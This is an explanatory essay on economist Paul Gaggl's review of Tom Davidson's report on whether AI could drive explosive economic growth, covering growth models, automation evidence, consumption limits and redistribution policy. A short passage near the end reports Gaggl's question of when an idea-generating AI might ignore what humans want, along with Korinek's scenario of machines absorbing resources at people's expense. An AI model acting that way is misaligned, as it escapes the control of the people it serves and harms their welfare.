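# Paul Gaggl's review of Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive economic growth

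## Davidson's report and how Gaggl came to review it

In June 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a long report by its researcher Tom Davidson on whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Paul Gaggl, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, was one of the outside readers who commented on it. His review consists of an email, a reply from Davidson and a short answer from Gaggl. Gaggl grants that AI could bring about such growth, "at least for some time", but questions how long it would last.

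### The question behind the report

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% annually, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks how likely "explosive growth" is before 2100. He defines it as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. His companion post for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the speed with the electrification of British and American homes and factories, which took from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years.

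Davidson asked the question because his colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2100 at roughly 80%, defining it as AI that makes GWP grow by 20 to 30% a year. If economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth all century, her estimate had to be badly wrong. Davidson looked for such grounds and did not find them. He concludes only that economics cannot rule out explosive growth by 2100, which he calls "plausible but far from certain".

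Economists who forecast growth mostly seem to think explosive growth is unlikely. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, the most thorough one Davidson found, the experts' mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none of them gave more than a one-in-ten chance to an average above 6%. Davidson discounts this result somewhat because the survey showed the experts only twentieth-century data and included no questions about extreme outcomes. That is fair, though an expert who took explosive growth seriously could still have given a higher upper estimate.

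### Ideas, output and people

In the richest countries, income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Over thousands of years, though, global growth has sped up greatly. On the estimates Davidson uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He proposes one mechanism to explain both patterns.

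Suppose that every hundred new ideas, such as a better way to farm or a custom that prevents illness, allow a population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with its first hundred. The larger population that results has more people to think of ideas, so it needs only 1,000 years for the next hundred, and the population after that needs 300. This is a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Output kept rising but no longer led to more people, so the loop broke and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could do research and other work as well as humans would restore the loop, because extra output can buy more computers and more AI systems, which then produce more ideas.

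This argument depends on the idea of an accumulable input, which is an input to production whose quantity rises when output rises. A bakery's ovens are accumulable because the bakery can spend its takings on more ovens, but the sunshine that ripens its wheat is not. In growth models, the standard equation for capital K (machines, buildings and so on) is dK/dt = sY − δK, where Y is output, s is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, so more output leads to more capital. Human labor followed a similar rule while food was scarce, but stopped following it after 1880. Robots that could do any human job would follow the capital equation, and so would make labor accumulable again.

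Accumulation alone produces growth, but not accelerating growth. To explain acceleration, Davidson relies on the fact, which the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two bakeries can use the same recipe, though each needs its own oven. Doubling the number of ovens and bakers doubles bread output. If the recipes improve as well, output more than doubles, and so does the sum available for reinvestment. Each doubling of the inputs then takes less time than the one before.

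The evidence that this happened is inconclusive. Davidson cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer of five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500 CE. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 tries, which is suggestive, but five regions is a small sample, and Davidson concedes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth instead explain the rise in the growth rate by a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution. The pre-modern data are too poor to show which explanation is right. If it was a one-off change, there is no old feedback loop for AI to restart, and the case for explosive growth needs other support.

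Growth since 1900 is also puzzling, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially while incomes have grown at a constant rate. Semi-endogenous growth models, which economists associate with Chad Jones, explain this by assuming that research drives growth but that people find the easiest ideas first, so steady growth takes more and more research effort. Davidson gives this kind of explanation for modern growth a probability of about 75%.

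In these models, economic growth should fade as the world's population grows more slowly, because the supply of new researchers should slow too. But if output can buy AI researchers, research effort can grow faster than any human population ever has, and economic growth accelerates as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

### Machines in place of workers

Davidson also reaches this conclusion through an argument that doesn't depend on ancient history. He imagines building a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain most from them. Output rises, and a second billion helps a little, but after ten billion, another billion does almost nothing because nobody is left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and in the standard models of modern growth it prevents an economy from growing indefinitely just by accumulating machines.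 If factories could also make AI systems that do whatever a person could do with a laptop, there would be no shortage of users. More machines would then produce more output, which would pay for more machines.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labor. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. A taxi company with ordinary cars has a σ close to zero because it can't use extra cars without extra drivers, while a company with driverless cars has a very high σ.

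If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling for any given number of workers, however much capital the economy acquires. If σ is above 1, enough capital can eventually replace any worker, though each successive worker may take more capital to replace. In Davidson's illustration, one unit of capital replaces the first worker, two units the second and three the third. When σ is infinite, every worker takes the same amount of capital to replace. In many of the models Davidson examined, a σ above 1 is the crucial condition for explosive growth, although some of them also need technology to keep improving.

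Both this argument and the one from ideas depend on AI that can replace people across a very wide range of work, including research and putting new technology to use. Partial success may not be enough, because an essential task that improves slowly can be a bottleneck that holds back everything else. In Davidson's example, machines make the bread and cheese for a cheese sandwich instantly, but a person still has to put them together, so sandwiches are made only as fast as that person works. He regards unforeseen bottlenecks as one of the strongest objections to his view.

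His remaining argument doesn't depend on a growth model. Growth has risen far above its previous range before, economists do not fully understand why, and 120 steady years are too few to show that it can never do so again. An economist in 1600 could hardly have imagined the factories that would make 3% growth normal. This is a decent reply to anyone who dismisses 30% growth as absurd. But it doesn't provide a number or give any particular role to AI, so a reader who distrusts the models has little more than a reason to keep the probability of such growth above zero.

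### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 someone will develop a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top-quality human could do working remotely. Given AI with that sort of economic effect, he gives an 80% chance that there is a strong tendency toward explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck stops it. The product of these is 27%. He adds a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI, which brings the total to 28%, and rounds this to 30%.

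Davidson does not defend the exact figure. He writes that on another day it might have been 15% or 60%, and the companion post gives a central estimate of about 25%. He does regard the claim that the probability is above 10% as robust. He thought a slowdown more likely than explosive growth, giving a probability of about 40% to a future in which output per person grows by less than 1.5% a year.

For his 30% estimate, Davidson counts growth as explosive if output per person grows by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. A fifteen-year boom that ended in stagnation would qualify, so the estimate could still be right even if Gaggl is correct that such growth would run out.

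### The reviewers

Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy and now works at the research organization Forethought, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*. His report relies heavily on growth theory, so it needed reviewers from economics, and Open Philanthropy asked for them (the companion post says it "elicited" reviews).

In an archived PDF copy from June 2022, Appendix H of Davidson's report lists the eight reviewers who agreed to publication, with a link to each one's comments. It labels Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner as reviewers of the final version. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Phillip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel don't have that label, and Davidson notes that he changed the report significantly after some of the reviews. Some objections in the earlier comments may therefore concern passages that he later rewrote.

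That appendix also connects Gaggl to his review, because the link beside his name leads to it. The document calls its two correspondents only "reviewer" and "author". The current web page still has the introduction to Appendix H but no longer has the list of names, so a reader who starts there can't tell who wrote the comments. The text fits the attribution, since the reviewer mentions thinking about how to steer innovation, as "Anton", presumably Korinek, also does.

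Gaggl reports spending about seven hours on the review, including reading, some background research and writing the email. The archived copy of Davidson's report is 95 pages long, and many of those pages are full of algebra. Seven hours is long enough to form a considered opinion of the argument but hardly long enough to check the derivations, which Gaggl does not claim to have done. Other reviewers went into more detail. Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* uses the same format of comment and reply, but is much longer and far more skeptical.

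Gaggl specializes in how technology affects workers, more than in the growth of the world economy over ten thousand years. His research, according to Belk College of Business' *Paul Gaggl*, concerns who gains and who loses when an economy adopts a new technology, from electricity to AI, and how this changes the division of income between labor and capital. He has a master's degree in computer science and economics from Vienna and a doctorate in economics from the University of California, Davis, according to his curriculum vitae, *Paul Gaggl* (2026). In 2021 he was a tenured associate professor at Charlotte and directed its master's program in economics. He is still an associate professor there, and the university's business school now also lists him as Director of AI Integration and Innovation.

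## What Gaggl says about AI replacing human labor

Gaggl begins *Comments from reviewer*, his exchange with Davidson, with growth theory. He thinks semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, give the most plausible account of past growth, including the change around the industrial revolution, when extra output stopped going mainly into feeding extra people and incomes began to rise steadily. Davidson also favors this explanation of modern growth. Gaggl says it should be straightforward to get Davidson's result, explosive growth, by adding AI to these models.

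### The pond

To illustrate, Gaggl supposes that research is the only possible source of explosive growth and that it resembles "fishing a finite but large number of ideas out of a pond". In this pond, ideas get harder to catch as more are caught. He notes that this would be consistent with the 2% growth of today's richest countries.

Growth economists already call this effect "fishing out". They set against it the fact that existing technology also helps researchers, as the internet did. The returns parameter φ is the net result of the two effects. In the simplest version that Davidson uses, technology A improves according to

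dA/dt = A^φ × X,

where X is research effort. If φ were exactly 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate permanently. If φ is below 1, the same doubling speeds up growth for a while and then wears off, so steady growth needs research effort that never stops rising. This is what Gaggl has in mind when he says that Jones's models have only "small" scale effects.

Gaggl finds it quite plausible that AI could completely replace people in producing ideas, while people remained "necessary" for producing objects, including new gadgets such as flying cars. He says that if AI were intelligent enough to keep catching fish at a constant and high rate, growth would surely exceed 2%. He doesn't know whether it would exceed 30%, but he sees no reason to rule that out: "I'm with the ignorants on this one: why not?" The "ignorants" are people who accept Davidson's argument from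 earlier jumps in growth, which Davidson calls the ignorance story.

Gaggl distinguishes AI that replaces researchers from AI that replaces the people who make things. He considers the first plausible and gives no reason why the second couldn't happen. When he discusses how long explosive growth might last, he assumes the second has happened.

In the pond analogy, where fish stand for ideas, catching the same number of fish each year produces a constant percentage growth rate only if each fish raises output by the same percentage. Economists often define an idea this way. Suppose each fish adds 1% and people now catch two a year, so output grows 2% a year. To reach 30% growth, AI would have to catch about 26 a year, and keep doing so as the fish became scarcer.

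A finite pond also runs out of ideas, whereas the formula above lets technology improve for as long as somebody does the research. If the pond held 1,000 such ideas, people would empty it in 500 years and the AI in 38, and either way output would end up about 21,000 times as high. Growth from ideas would then stop. Gaggl doesn't spell this out, and his main argument about how long growth could last concerns how much people can consume.

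### How much research 30% growth would take

The calculations here and in the next part apply Davidson's formulas to Gaggl's pond case. They are not in his review, which gives no numbers for the pond.

When growth is steady, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by (1 − φ). Davidson often uses a φ of −2 in his calculations, close to the −2.1 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 from twentieth-century US data. At −2, technology grows only a third as fast as research effort. If output grows at the same rate as technology, 30% annual growth requires AI research effort to rise by 90% a year with continuous compounding, or about 120% with annual compounding (1.3 cubed is roughly 2.2). If research effort rises by 20% a year, output grows by less than 7%.

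Much depends on φ, and estimates of it vary widely. In a 2001 model, Chad Jones tried several values and chose 0.5 as the best fit to 10,000 years of population and income data. Bloom and colleagues found 0.8 for computer hardware alone.

| φ | What it describes | Research growth needed for 30% technology growth | Technology growth if research grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | US economy, twentieth century | 93% | 6.5% |
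| −2 | Rounded value used here | 90% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | Jones's model of the last 10,000 years | 15% | 40% |
| 0.8 | Computer hardware | 6% | 100% |

The twentieth-century value seems safest for the economy as a whole because it comes from the period with the best data and from the kind of research that AI would take over. The hardware value is for a single field with exceptionally fast progress.

At φ = −2, ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14 but require about 2,600 times as much research effort. If the price of a unit of AI research stayed the same relative to everything else, research would need 190 times its original share of output. A society that began by spending 1% of its output on AI research would need to spend 190% by the end of the decade. The share would stay constant only if the relative price of AI research fell by about 41% a year.

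### Replacing researchers only, or workers as well

Gaggl doesn't discuss what funds the search for new ideas. In Davidson's models, output funds this research, so growth accelerates only if the extra research that higher output buys more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Take Gaggl's scenario first, with AI doing all the research and people still indispensable for making goods. If the workforce is constant, piling up machines in factories eventually achieves nothing, and output rises only as technology does, in proportion to A^η. The exponent η measures how strongly technology raises output. The stock of AI researchers can't outgrow the output that pays for it for long, so it too rises as A^η. Research effort then rises as A^(ηβ), where β measures the returns to adding more AI researchers. Meanwhile, the effort needed for each further 1% improvement in technology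 rises as A^(1−φ). Growth accelerates only if the first exponent is larger:

ηβ > 1 − φ.

With constant returns, η and β are both 1, so the left side is 1, the right side is 3, and the condition fails. Each doubling of technology allows twice as much research but makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

If AI can also replace people in making goods, machines can produce more machines without waiting for new ideas or new workers. Davidson's condition becomes

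ηβ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ,

where α measures the returns in goods production to capital and labor together. He allows for some input that nobody can make more of, such as land, by setting the returns slightly below 1. If α and β are both 0.9 and η is 1, the left side is 9 and the right side is still 3, so growth accelerates. (Davidson's page gives the assumption as α + β = 0.9, but his figure of 9 follows only if each of them is 0.9.) He concludes that replacing labor in both kinds of production would probably produce accelerating growth, while replacing it in just one might not.

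In the scenario Gaggl describes, the feedback loop therefore fails, at least with the twentieth-century value of φ. His argument depends on the assumption that AI keeps finding new ideas at a high, constant rate. In the model, maintaining a constant rate requires ever more research effort, which output alone can't fund if people still make all the objects.

Davidson discusses this case in an appendix, under the name "search limits", which he takes from a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He accepts that full automation of research might not lead to explosive growth, but still expects that it would. One of his replies is that growth would rise temporarily while AI was taking over research. At φ = −2, for example, a one-off thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually leave technology ten times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, equivalent to almost nine years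 of growth at 30%. But the gain would come quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the period above 30% could be short.

Davidson is most convinced by the reply that automating a task is itself a research problem. An AI that could replace every engineer could also design the robots that replace factory workers, which would move the economy from the case that doesn't produce explosive growth to the one that does. This reply is good if people are still needed only because nobody has worked out how to replace them, but weaker if customers insist on a human or if building the robots takes decades.

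Davidson also points out that φ may be higher in the fields that matter most for making AI cheaper. Besides the 0.8 for hardware, he cites data that imply about 0.85 for machine-learning software. If AI research mostly improved AI, its price might fall fast enough to keep research affordable even as new ideas became harder to find in other fields. He presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim it is likely.

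Gaggl uses none of these replies, but his conclusion doesn't depend on all of them, because he claims only that explosive growth could happen for a while.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, make the same distinction in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The 2025 revision treats using AI to produce goods separately from using it to produce technology. The distinction in Gaggl's email is thus standard in this literature, and the growth conditions above show why economists use it.

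### What Gaggl had measured

Gaggl had already studied how far computers replace people. In *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, Eden and Gaggl (2017) divided US income since 1950 among workers, computers and software, and other capital. Labor's share fell from 63.6% in 1950 to 57.1% in 2013, while the computer and software share rose from 0.6% to 4.1%. From 1967, they could also divide workers between "routine" jobs, such as clerical and production work, and "non-routine" jobs, which include managers, professionals and service workers. The routine group's share of national income fell from 37% to 21%, while the non-routine group's rose from 26% to 36%.

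They then fitted a model of production to these trends. The elasticity of substitution σ was 1.43 between computers and non-routine workers. It was 8.04 between routine workers and the combination of computers and non-routine workers, so firms could replace routine workers very easily. To estimate the effect of cheaper computers, they simulated the economy with the actual changes in computer prices and depreciation, and again with both held at their initial levels. The changes accounted for a fall in labor's share of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly half of the actual decline.

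In the simulation, routine workers' share of income fell by 13.4 percentage points between 1967 and 2013. Other workers gained 10.5 of those points, and the owners of computers gained the other 2.9. Output rose by about 14% in the long run, less than half of what explosive growth would add in one year. The benefit to people alive in 1980 was equivalent to a permanent 4% increase in consumption.

These figures come from matching a model to trends, so they can't establish that computers caused the changes. The authors think automation is unlikely to be the only reason for the fall in routine workers' share, and mention offshoring and trade as others. They also assume that workers can move freely between routine and non-routine jobs, which a laid-off machine operator might not be able to do. The 8.04 in particular depends on this assumption. When they treated the two groups as entirely different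 kinds of labor, the estimates no longer fitted their type of model.

Although σ is above 1 for computers, the economy has not passed the threshold in Davidson's models, because that threshold concerns capital as a whole. Almost all estimates of σ for total capital are 1 or less, as Eden and Gaggl (2019) point out in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*. Computers and software substitute well for labor, and their cost relative to wages fell by almost 80% in the United States after 1975, but they make up only around 5% of the value of the capital stock. Using data from nearly 40 high-income countries, Eden and Gaggl attribute about 40% of the decline in labor's share in the United States, and more than a quarter of the decline worldwide, to cheaper computers.

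Between 1950 and 2013, the US economy was far from meeting another of Davidson's conditions for accelerating growth. In a version of the model where σ is exactly 1, growth accelerates once capital's share of income exceeds 75% in both goods production and research. In Eden and Gaggl's figures, capital's overall share in the United States rose from 36% to 43% over those 63 years. At that pace, it would take about another 300 years to reach 75%. This extrapolation is useful only for describing the computers people had in that period. AI that could do non-routine work would change the pace, and Davidson gives this threshold limited weight anyway.

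In *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, Gaggl and Wright used a British tax break to find evidence of cause and effect. From 2000 to 2004, small firms could deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. The main limit for eligibility was 50 employees. A firm with 49 workers is much like one with 52, so any sudden difference at the limit probably came from the tax break.

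Firms just under the limit spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware. Their average pay was £23 a week higher. Managers, professionals and technical staff together earned £42 a week more, though the authors found little effect on managers alone. Sales, clerical and administrative staff earned about £9 a week less, but this result is only weakly statistically significant, and there was no clear effect on manual workers. The authors found no matching jump in pay before the tax break began, or among public-sector workers, whose employers couldn't claim it.

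The differences in pay disappeared after 2004, even though the firms still had their computers. The authors suggest that larger firms may have caught up, or that small firms may have abandoned some of the management changes they had made when they invested, but they call the result "something of a mystery". The study is good evidence about the short-run effects of office computers in smallish firms, but weaker evidence about lasting effects.

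Neither the British study nor the work with Eden tests the pond scenario, measures φ, or estimates what happens when machines take over research. Research is non-routine mental work, and the British tax break made people who do such work more valuable. Gaggl's view that AI could replace them completely is a judgment about a new technology. It goes well beyond his data and in some ways against the pattern in it. The papers do support his habit of asking which tasks a machine replaces. Office computers raised average pay in non-routine mental work and seem to have lowered it in clerical and sales work. A single value of σ for "labor" would have hidden that difference, which is the most important result.

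## How long 30% growth could last, and what follows for policy

To estimate how long explosive growth could last, Gaggl sets aside the pond example and assumes that AI replaces people in all production. He also assumes that people still control the AI and own everything it makes, and that the only reason to raise output per person is to let people consume more. In such a world, he says, the only constraints are time and space. People have finite lives to consume things in, and "unless we move to Mars, there's only so much space on earth".

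### The Bill Gates ceiling

Gaggl asks how many years of 30% growth it would take to bring everyone up to the consumption of Jeff Bezos or Bill Gates. Gates's net worth rose by about $4 billion between 2017 and 2018, and Gaggl treats that as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume in a year. He starts from average output per person of $23,038 in 2017, which he takes from the Penn World Table, a dataset that economists use to compare countries' incomes. Output per person would have to grow about 174,000-fold. He gives the answer without the working, but the working is short:

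ln(4,000,000,000 / 23,038) / ln(1.3) = 12.06 / 0.262 ≈ 46 years.

At 2% growth the divisor is ln(1.02), or 0.0198, and the answer is about 609 years.

He also lets the population grow, citing an estimate that the earth could support 15 billion people, about twice the current number. Doubling the population doubles the output needed, which adds 2.6 years and brings the total to just under 49. With 100 billion people the total is about 56. At 2% growth the two cases take about 644 and 740 years, within his range of 600 to 800. The population probably couldn't reach 100 billion in 56 years, since that would take growth of 4.7% a year, roughly twice the peak rate of the 1960s. This doesn't weaken his argument, because a smaller population would reach the ceiling sooner.

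The $4 billion is a gain in Gates's net worth, which is an odd measure of consumption. It is what he had left after his spending, and it can come entirely from rising share prices, so he may have consumed far less. Output per person overstates consumption, because some output goes into new machines, and an economy growing by 30% a year might reinvest most of what it produced. If people consumed only a tenth of output, they would reach the ceiling about nine years later than if they consumed all of it.

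Gaggl's starting figure also looks high. *List of countries by GDP (PPP) per capita*, a rough source, gives a world average of $18,381 for 2019. Gaggl may have taken a simple average across countries, which would count Luxembourg as heavily as India. *Penn World Table 10.0* covers 183 countries, many of them small. This is a guess, because he doesn't explain how he got the number. The difference hardly matters, since starting from $18,381 adds less than a year and even halving his figure adds only 2.6 years.

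These errors matter little because, at 30% annual growth, output grows tenfold every 8.8 years. The ceiling on output matters more because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of thousands.

| Most a person could consume in a year | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6 | 74 |
| $1 million | 14 | 190 |
| $4 billion (Gaggl) | 46 | 609 |
| $4 trillion | 72 | 958 |

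Davidson counts growth as explosive only if it lasts at least ten years at 30% or more, which would take output per person from $23,038 to at least about $318,000. If people had all they wanted at that level, growth would stop too soon to count as explosive, and Gaggl's argument would be a reason to lower Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth. People who already have that much money mostly seem to want more, so the level at which growth would stop is probably higher. If it is anywhere from $1 million to $4 billion, Gaggl's conclusion that explosive growth could last "a few decades" is about right, or slightly generous at the lower end.

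Gaggl leaves out energy as a constraint. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million, roughly 8,600 times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing at 30% a year would need all of that sunlight after about 35 years, 11 years before it reached Gaggl's ceiling. Nuclear fusion wouldn't help for long, because the energy people use ends up as heat. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula for waste heat, 30% growth would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in under 40 years.

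Energy use doesn't have to rise in step with output. But to provide $4 billion per person from sunlight alone, the economy would have to cut its energy use per dollar to a twentieth of today's level or less, even if it captured all the sunlight. At today's energy use per dollar, the $1 million ceiling would take only about half a percent of the sunlight. Physical limits are a serious problem for Gaggl's highest figure but a minor one for the lower figures in the table.

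### The Golden Rule and Ramsey's bliss

Gaggl asks what the point of further AI research would be once "we reach Phelps' 'Golden Rule consumption'". The term comes from *The golden rule of accumulation* (Phelps, 1961) and does not mean having enough.

The Golden Rule concerns saving. An economy that saves very little has few machines and produces little. An economy that saves nearly everything has plenty of machines but uses almost all its output to replace them as they wear out. Somewhere in between is the saving rate that gives the highest consumption people can keep up forever. In the simplest model, without technical progress, lasting consumption per worker is

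c = f(k) − (n + δ)k,

where k is capital per worker, f(k) is output per worker, n is the growth rate of the workforce and δ is again the rate at which capital wears out. Consumption is highest when one more unit of capital adds exactly n + δ to output. Macmillan's *The Golden Rule Level of Capital*, a textbook chapter, uses the name for the capital stock at that point. The scientific background to Phelps's Nobel Prize (2006) describes his result as a rule of thumb for long-run saving that treats all generations equally. A very poor country could follow it exactly and still be hungry.

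Gaggl's scenario may not have a Golden Rule. Phelps proved that one exists under certain conditions, and one of them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Golden Rule in Growth Models*, is that production requires some labor. If machines can make everything, including more machines, each extra machine adds as much output as the last. As long as a machine produces more than is needed to maintain it, saving more always allows more consumption later, so no saving rate is best in Phelps's sense.

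Gaggl's ceiling is closer to what Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called "Bliss", the highest rate of enjoyment a community can obtain after subtracting the unpleasantness of work. Ramsey thought enjoyment might stop rising either because more capital no longer produced more income or leisure, or because people were already enjoying life as much as they conceivably could. Gaggl's ceiling is the second case, which economists now call satiation.

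Ramsey also had an answer to the question about further research, at least for saving in general. His rule is that

saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − current enjoyment,

where marginal utility is the benefit from spending one more pound. As people approach Bliss, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the reason to give anything up for the future goes with it. The same reasoning applies to research whose only purpose is to raise consumption.

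To illustrate the rule, Ramsey set Bliss at a family income of £5,000 a year and calculated that a family with £500 should save about £300 of it. With 30% annual growth, that family's income would reach Bliss in under nine years. Ramsey made up these figures, but they show how much Gaggl's result depends on choosing a very rich man.

### Would people run out of things to want?

Davidson liked the idea of "Bill Gates consumption" but thought 30% growth might last longer than Gaggl's calculation suggests. More research could improve technology, and so raise consumption further, without using more resources. Ramsey had also noted that future inventions might raise the level of Bliss, though his theory left out most new inventions.

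Gaggl agrees with Davidson that there are many reasons growth might continue. He adds that people who had enough of everything might start to want more variety instead. In that case, innovation would continue and people would keep getting happier, but GWP per person might grow slowly or not at all.

Useful new products can fail to raise measured output, as Trammell (2026) shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth rates of each good's quantity, weighted by the good's share of spending. Trammell imagines an economy that at first produces only food, and produces 5% more of it each year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year once it is established. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy food, so as food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets,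 and measured growth falls from 5% toward 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus the music, so they are better off, but measured real output ends up lower than it would have been.

This is good support for Gaggl's reply, but growth slows only if output of the new goods grows more slowly than output of the old ones. Trammell gives some reasons to expect that, such as researchers having to divide their efforts among more products. But if AI could expand the supply of each new product as fast as it expanded the supply of the old ones, variety alone wouldn't slow growth.

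Trammell doesn't predict that variety will prevent fast growth. In his median case, growth peaks at about ten times its current rate, roughly Davidson's threshold, and he gives substantial weight to far higher rates. He notes that 25 years of 30% growth would multiply output by about three orders of magnitude (more exactly, about 700), and says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between variety and quantity.

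Gates is also a doubtful guide to the limits of consumption because he can buy only what exists. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, suggest that Gates and Bezos may gain almost nothing from spending more. They compare the two men with Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. Rothschild's spending would have been a poor measure of the limits of consumption because he could not buy antibiotics, which did not yet exist.

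Trammell and Jones estimate how much new and better goods have mattered by looking at what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, since people pay more to stay alive when life is better. On this measure, the value of remaining life to an average American may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling on the usual method. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. They report that a rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate would turn the gain into a fall of more than half.

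Davidson and Gaggl are too confident that anyone would supply the extra variety. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul 2017) models an economy in which people can have enough of any one good but always benefit from new kinds. If they have enough of every existing good, a planner should always move some resources into inventing a new one, because people lose almost nothing from having slightly less of the old goods. A market may not do this, because prices still reflect what the old goods cost to make, even though nobody benefits from having more of them. Inventing a new good then looks expensive, although people would give up almost nothing of value for it. The economy can get stuck with satiated people and no innovation. Gaggl asks what the point of further research would be, and in this model it would give people new kinds of goods they benefit from, but private firms may have no reason to do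 it.

### Who stays in charge

The calculation assumes that people control the AI and own what it produces, which Gaggl himself questions. He asks when an AI that generates the ideas driving growth will "have the idea to ignore what humans want", and why, if it did, it would look for ideas that increase growth instead of pursuing other things it cared about.

Gaggl doesn't try to answer the question, and refers to "very interesting work" by Anton Korinek. He probably means the kind of work that the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes. Korinek proposes that economists treat both people and intelligent machines as agents that absorb resources and contribute to production. Very capable machines, or people enhanced by technology, might acquire a growing share of scarce resources and leave ordinary people with too little to live on.

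A failure of control would undermine the consumption ceiling as well as human welfare. In slides titled *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand, because machines could produce goods for other machines. Growth could then continue long after every person had enough, or while people had less and less. It could also stop early if the machines pursued something that doesn't count as output. Gaggl's estimate of 46 years therefore applies only if control does not fail, as he says when he sets out his assumptions.

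### Is it worth steering innovation?

Gaggl's other policy question is about steering innovation, or using policy to encourage technology that assists workers instead of replacing them. He tells Davidson the reason for steering is that firms seem to have innovated mainly to cut labor costs. What is profitable for a firm may be bad for society if it causes inequality, unrest or even coups. A government can try to prevent the inequality by steering technology, or let technology develop and redistribute income afterward.

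Gaggl doubts that steering would be worth the effort if replacing all workers could bring everyone to maximum consumption within a few decades. Governments could instead redistribute income during the transition and let automation continue. He calls the assumptions behind this argument "very big IFs". Davidson thought steering would probably be good on balance even if explosive growth was possible.

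Gaggl's suggestion challenges a premise of the research at the time. The April 2020 version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) assumed that every able-bodied worker should have access to a well-paid job, either because jobs give life meaning or for political reasons. Someone who believes that jobs give life meaning won't be satisfied by a large income without work. Gaggl measures success by consumption, so he gives jobs no value of their own, although he does worry about unrest.

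The latest version, from 2026, is closer to his position. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good the less efficient the social safety net is. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it could allow whatever technology produced the most and share out the proceeds. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering at first increase, because more workers need help. Past a threshold they decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. For example, a tool that makes someone 10% more productive is worth $5,000 a year if their work is worth $50,000, but only $50 if a machine can do the same work for $500. Korinek and Stiglitz would then steer technology mainly toward improving people's lives and less toward making their labor more productive.

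So they agree with Gaggl about where policy should end up if machines make labor nearly worthless, but they differ about the years before that. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek recommends both steering AI now and preparing to share income that doesn't come from work. Governments could steer AI by, for example, cutting taxes on labor and funding research into tools that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. This would give them time to build institutions for sharing the income. One of his suggestions is a universal income that starts small and rises automatically as non-labor income grows.

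The arithmetic supports Gaggl, because 30% growth would quickly make redistribution affordable. Paying everyone $23,038 a year, the average output per person he starts from, would take 77% of all output after one year of such growth. It would take 27% after five years, 7% after ten and about 0.5% after twenty. The payments would take the largest share of output in the early years, when most of the displaced workers would need help.

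A society that can afford redistribution might still not do it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. Total output rises enough that every worker could be better off, but only if the government taxes the workers who gain and pays the ones who lose. Stiglitz is pessimistic about the politics, and warned in an interview that Gioino (2026) reported for *Fortune* that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality". Workers whom nobody needs can't strike, so they might find it harder to demand a share than workers did in the past. Gaggl thinks it "conceivable" that nobody would object to sharing equally once there was enough for everyone. That may be true near the end of his 46 years, but the important decisions about redistribution would come near the beginning.

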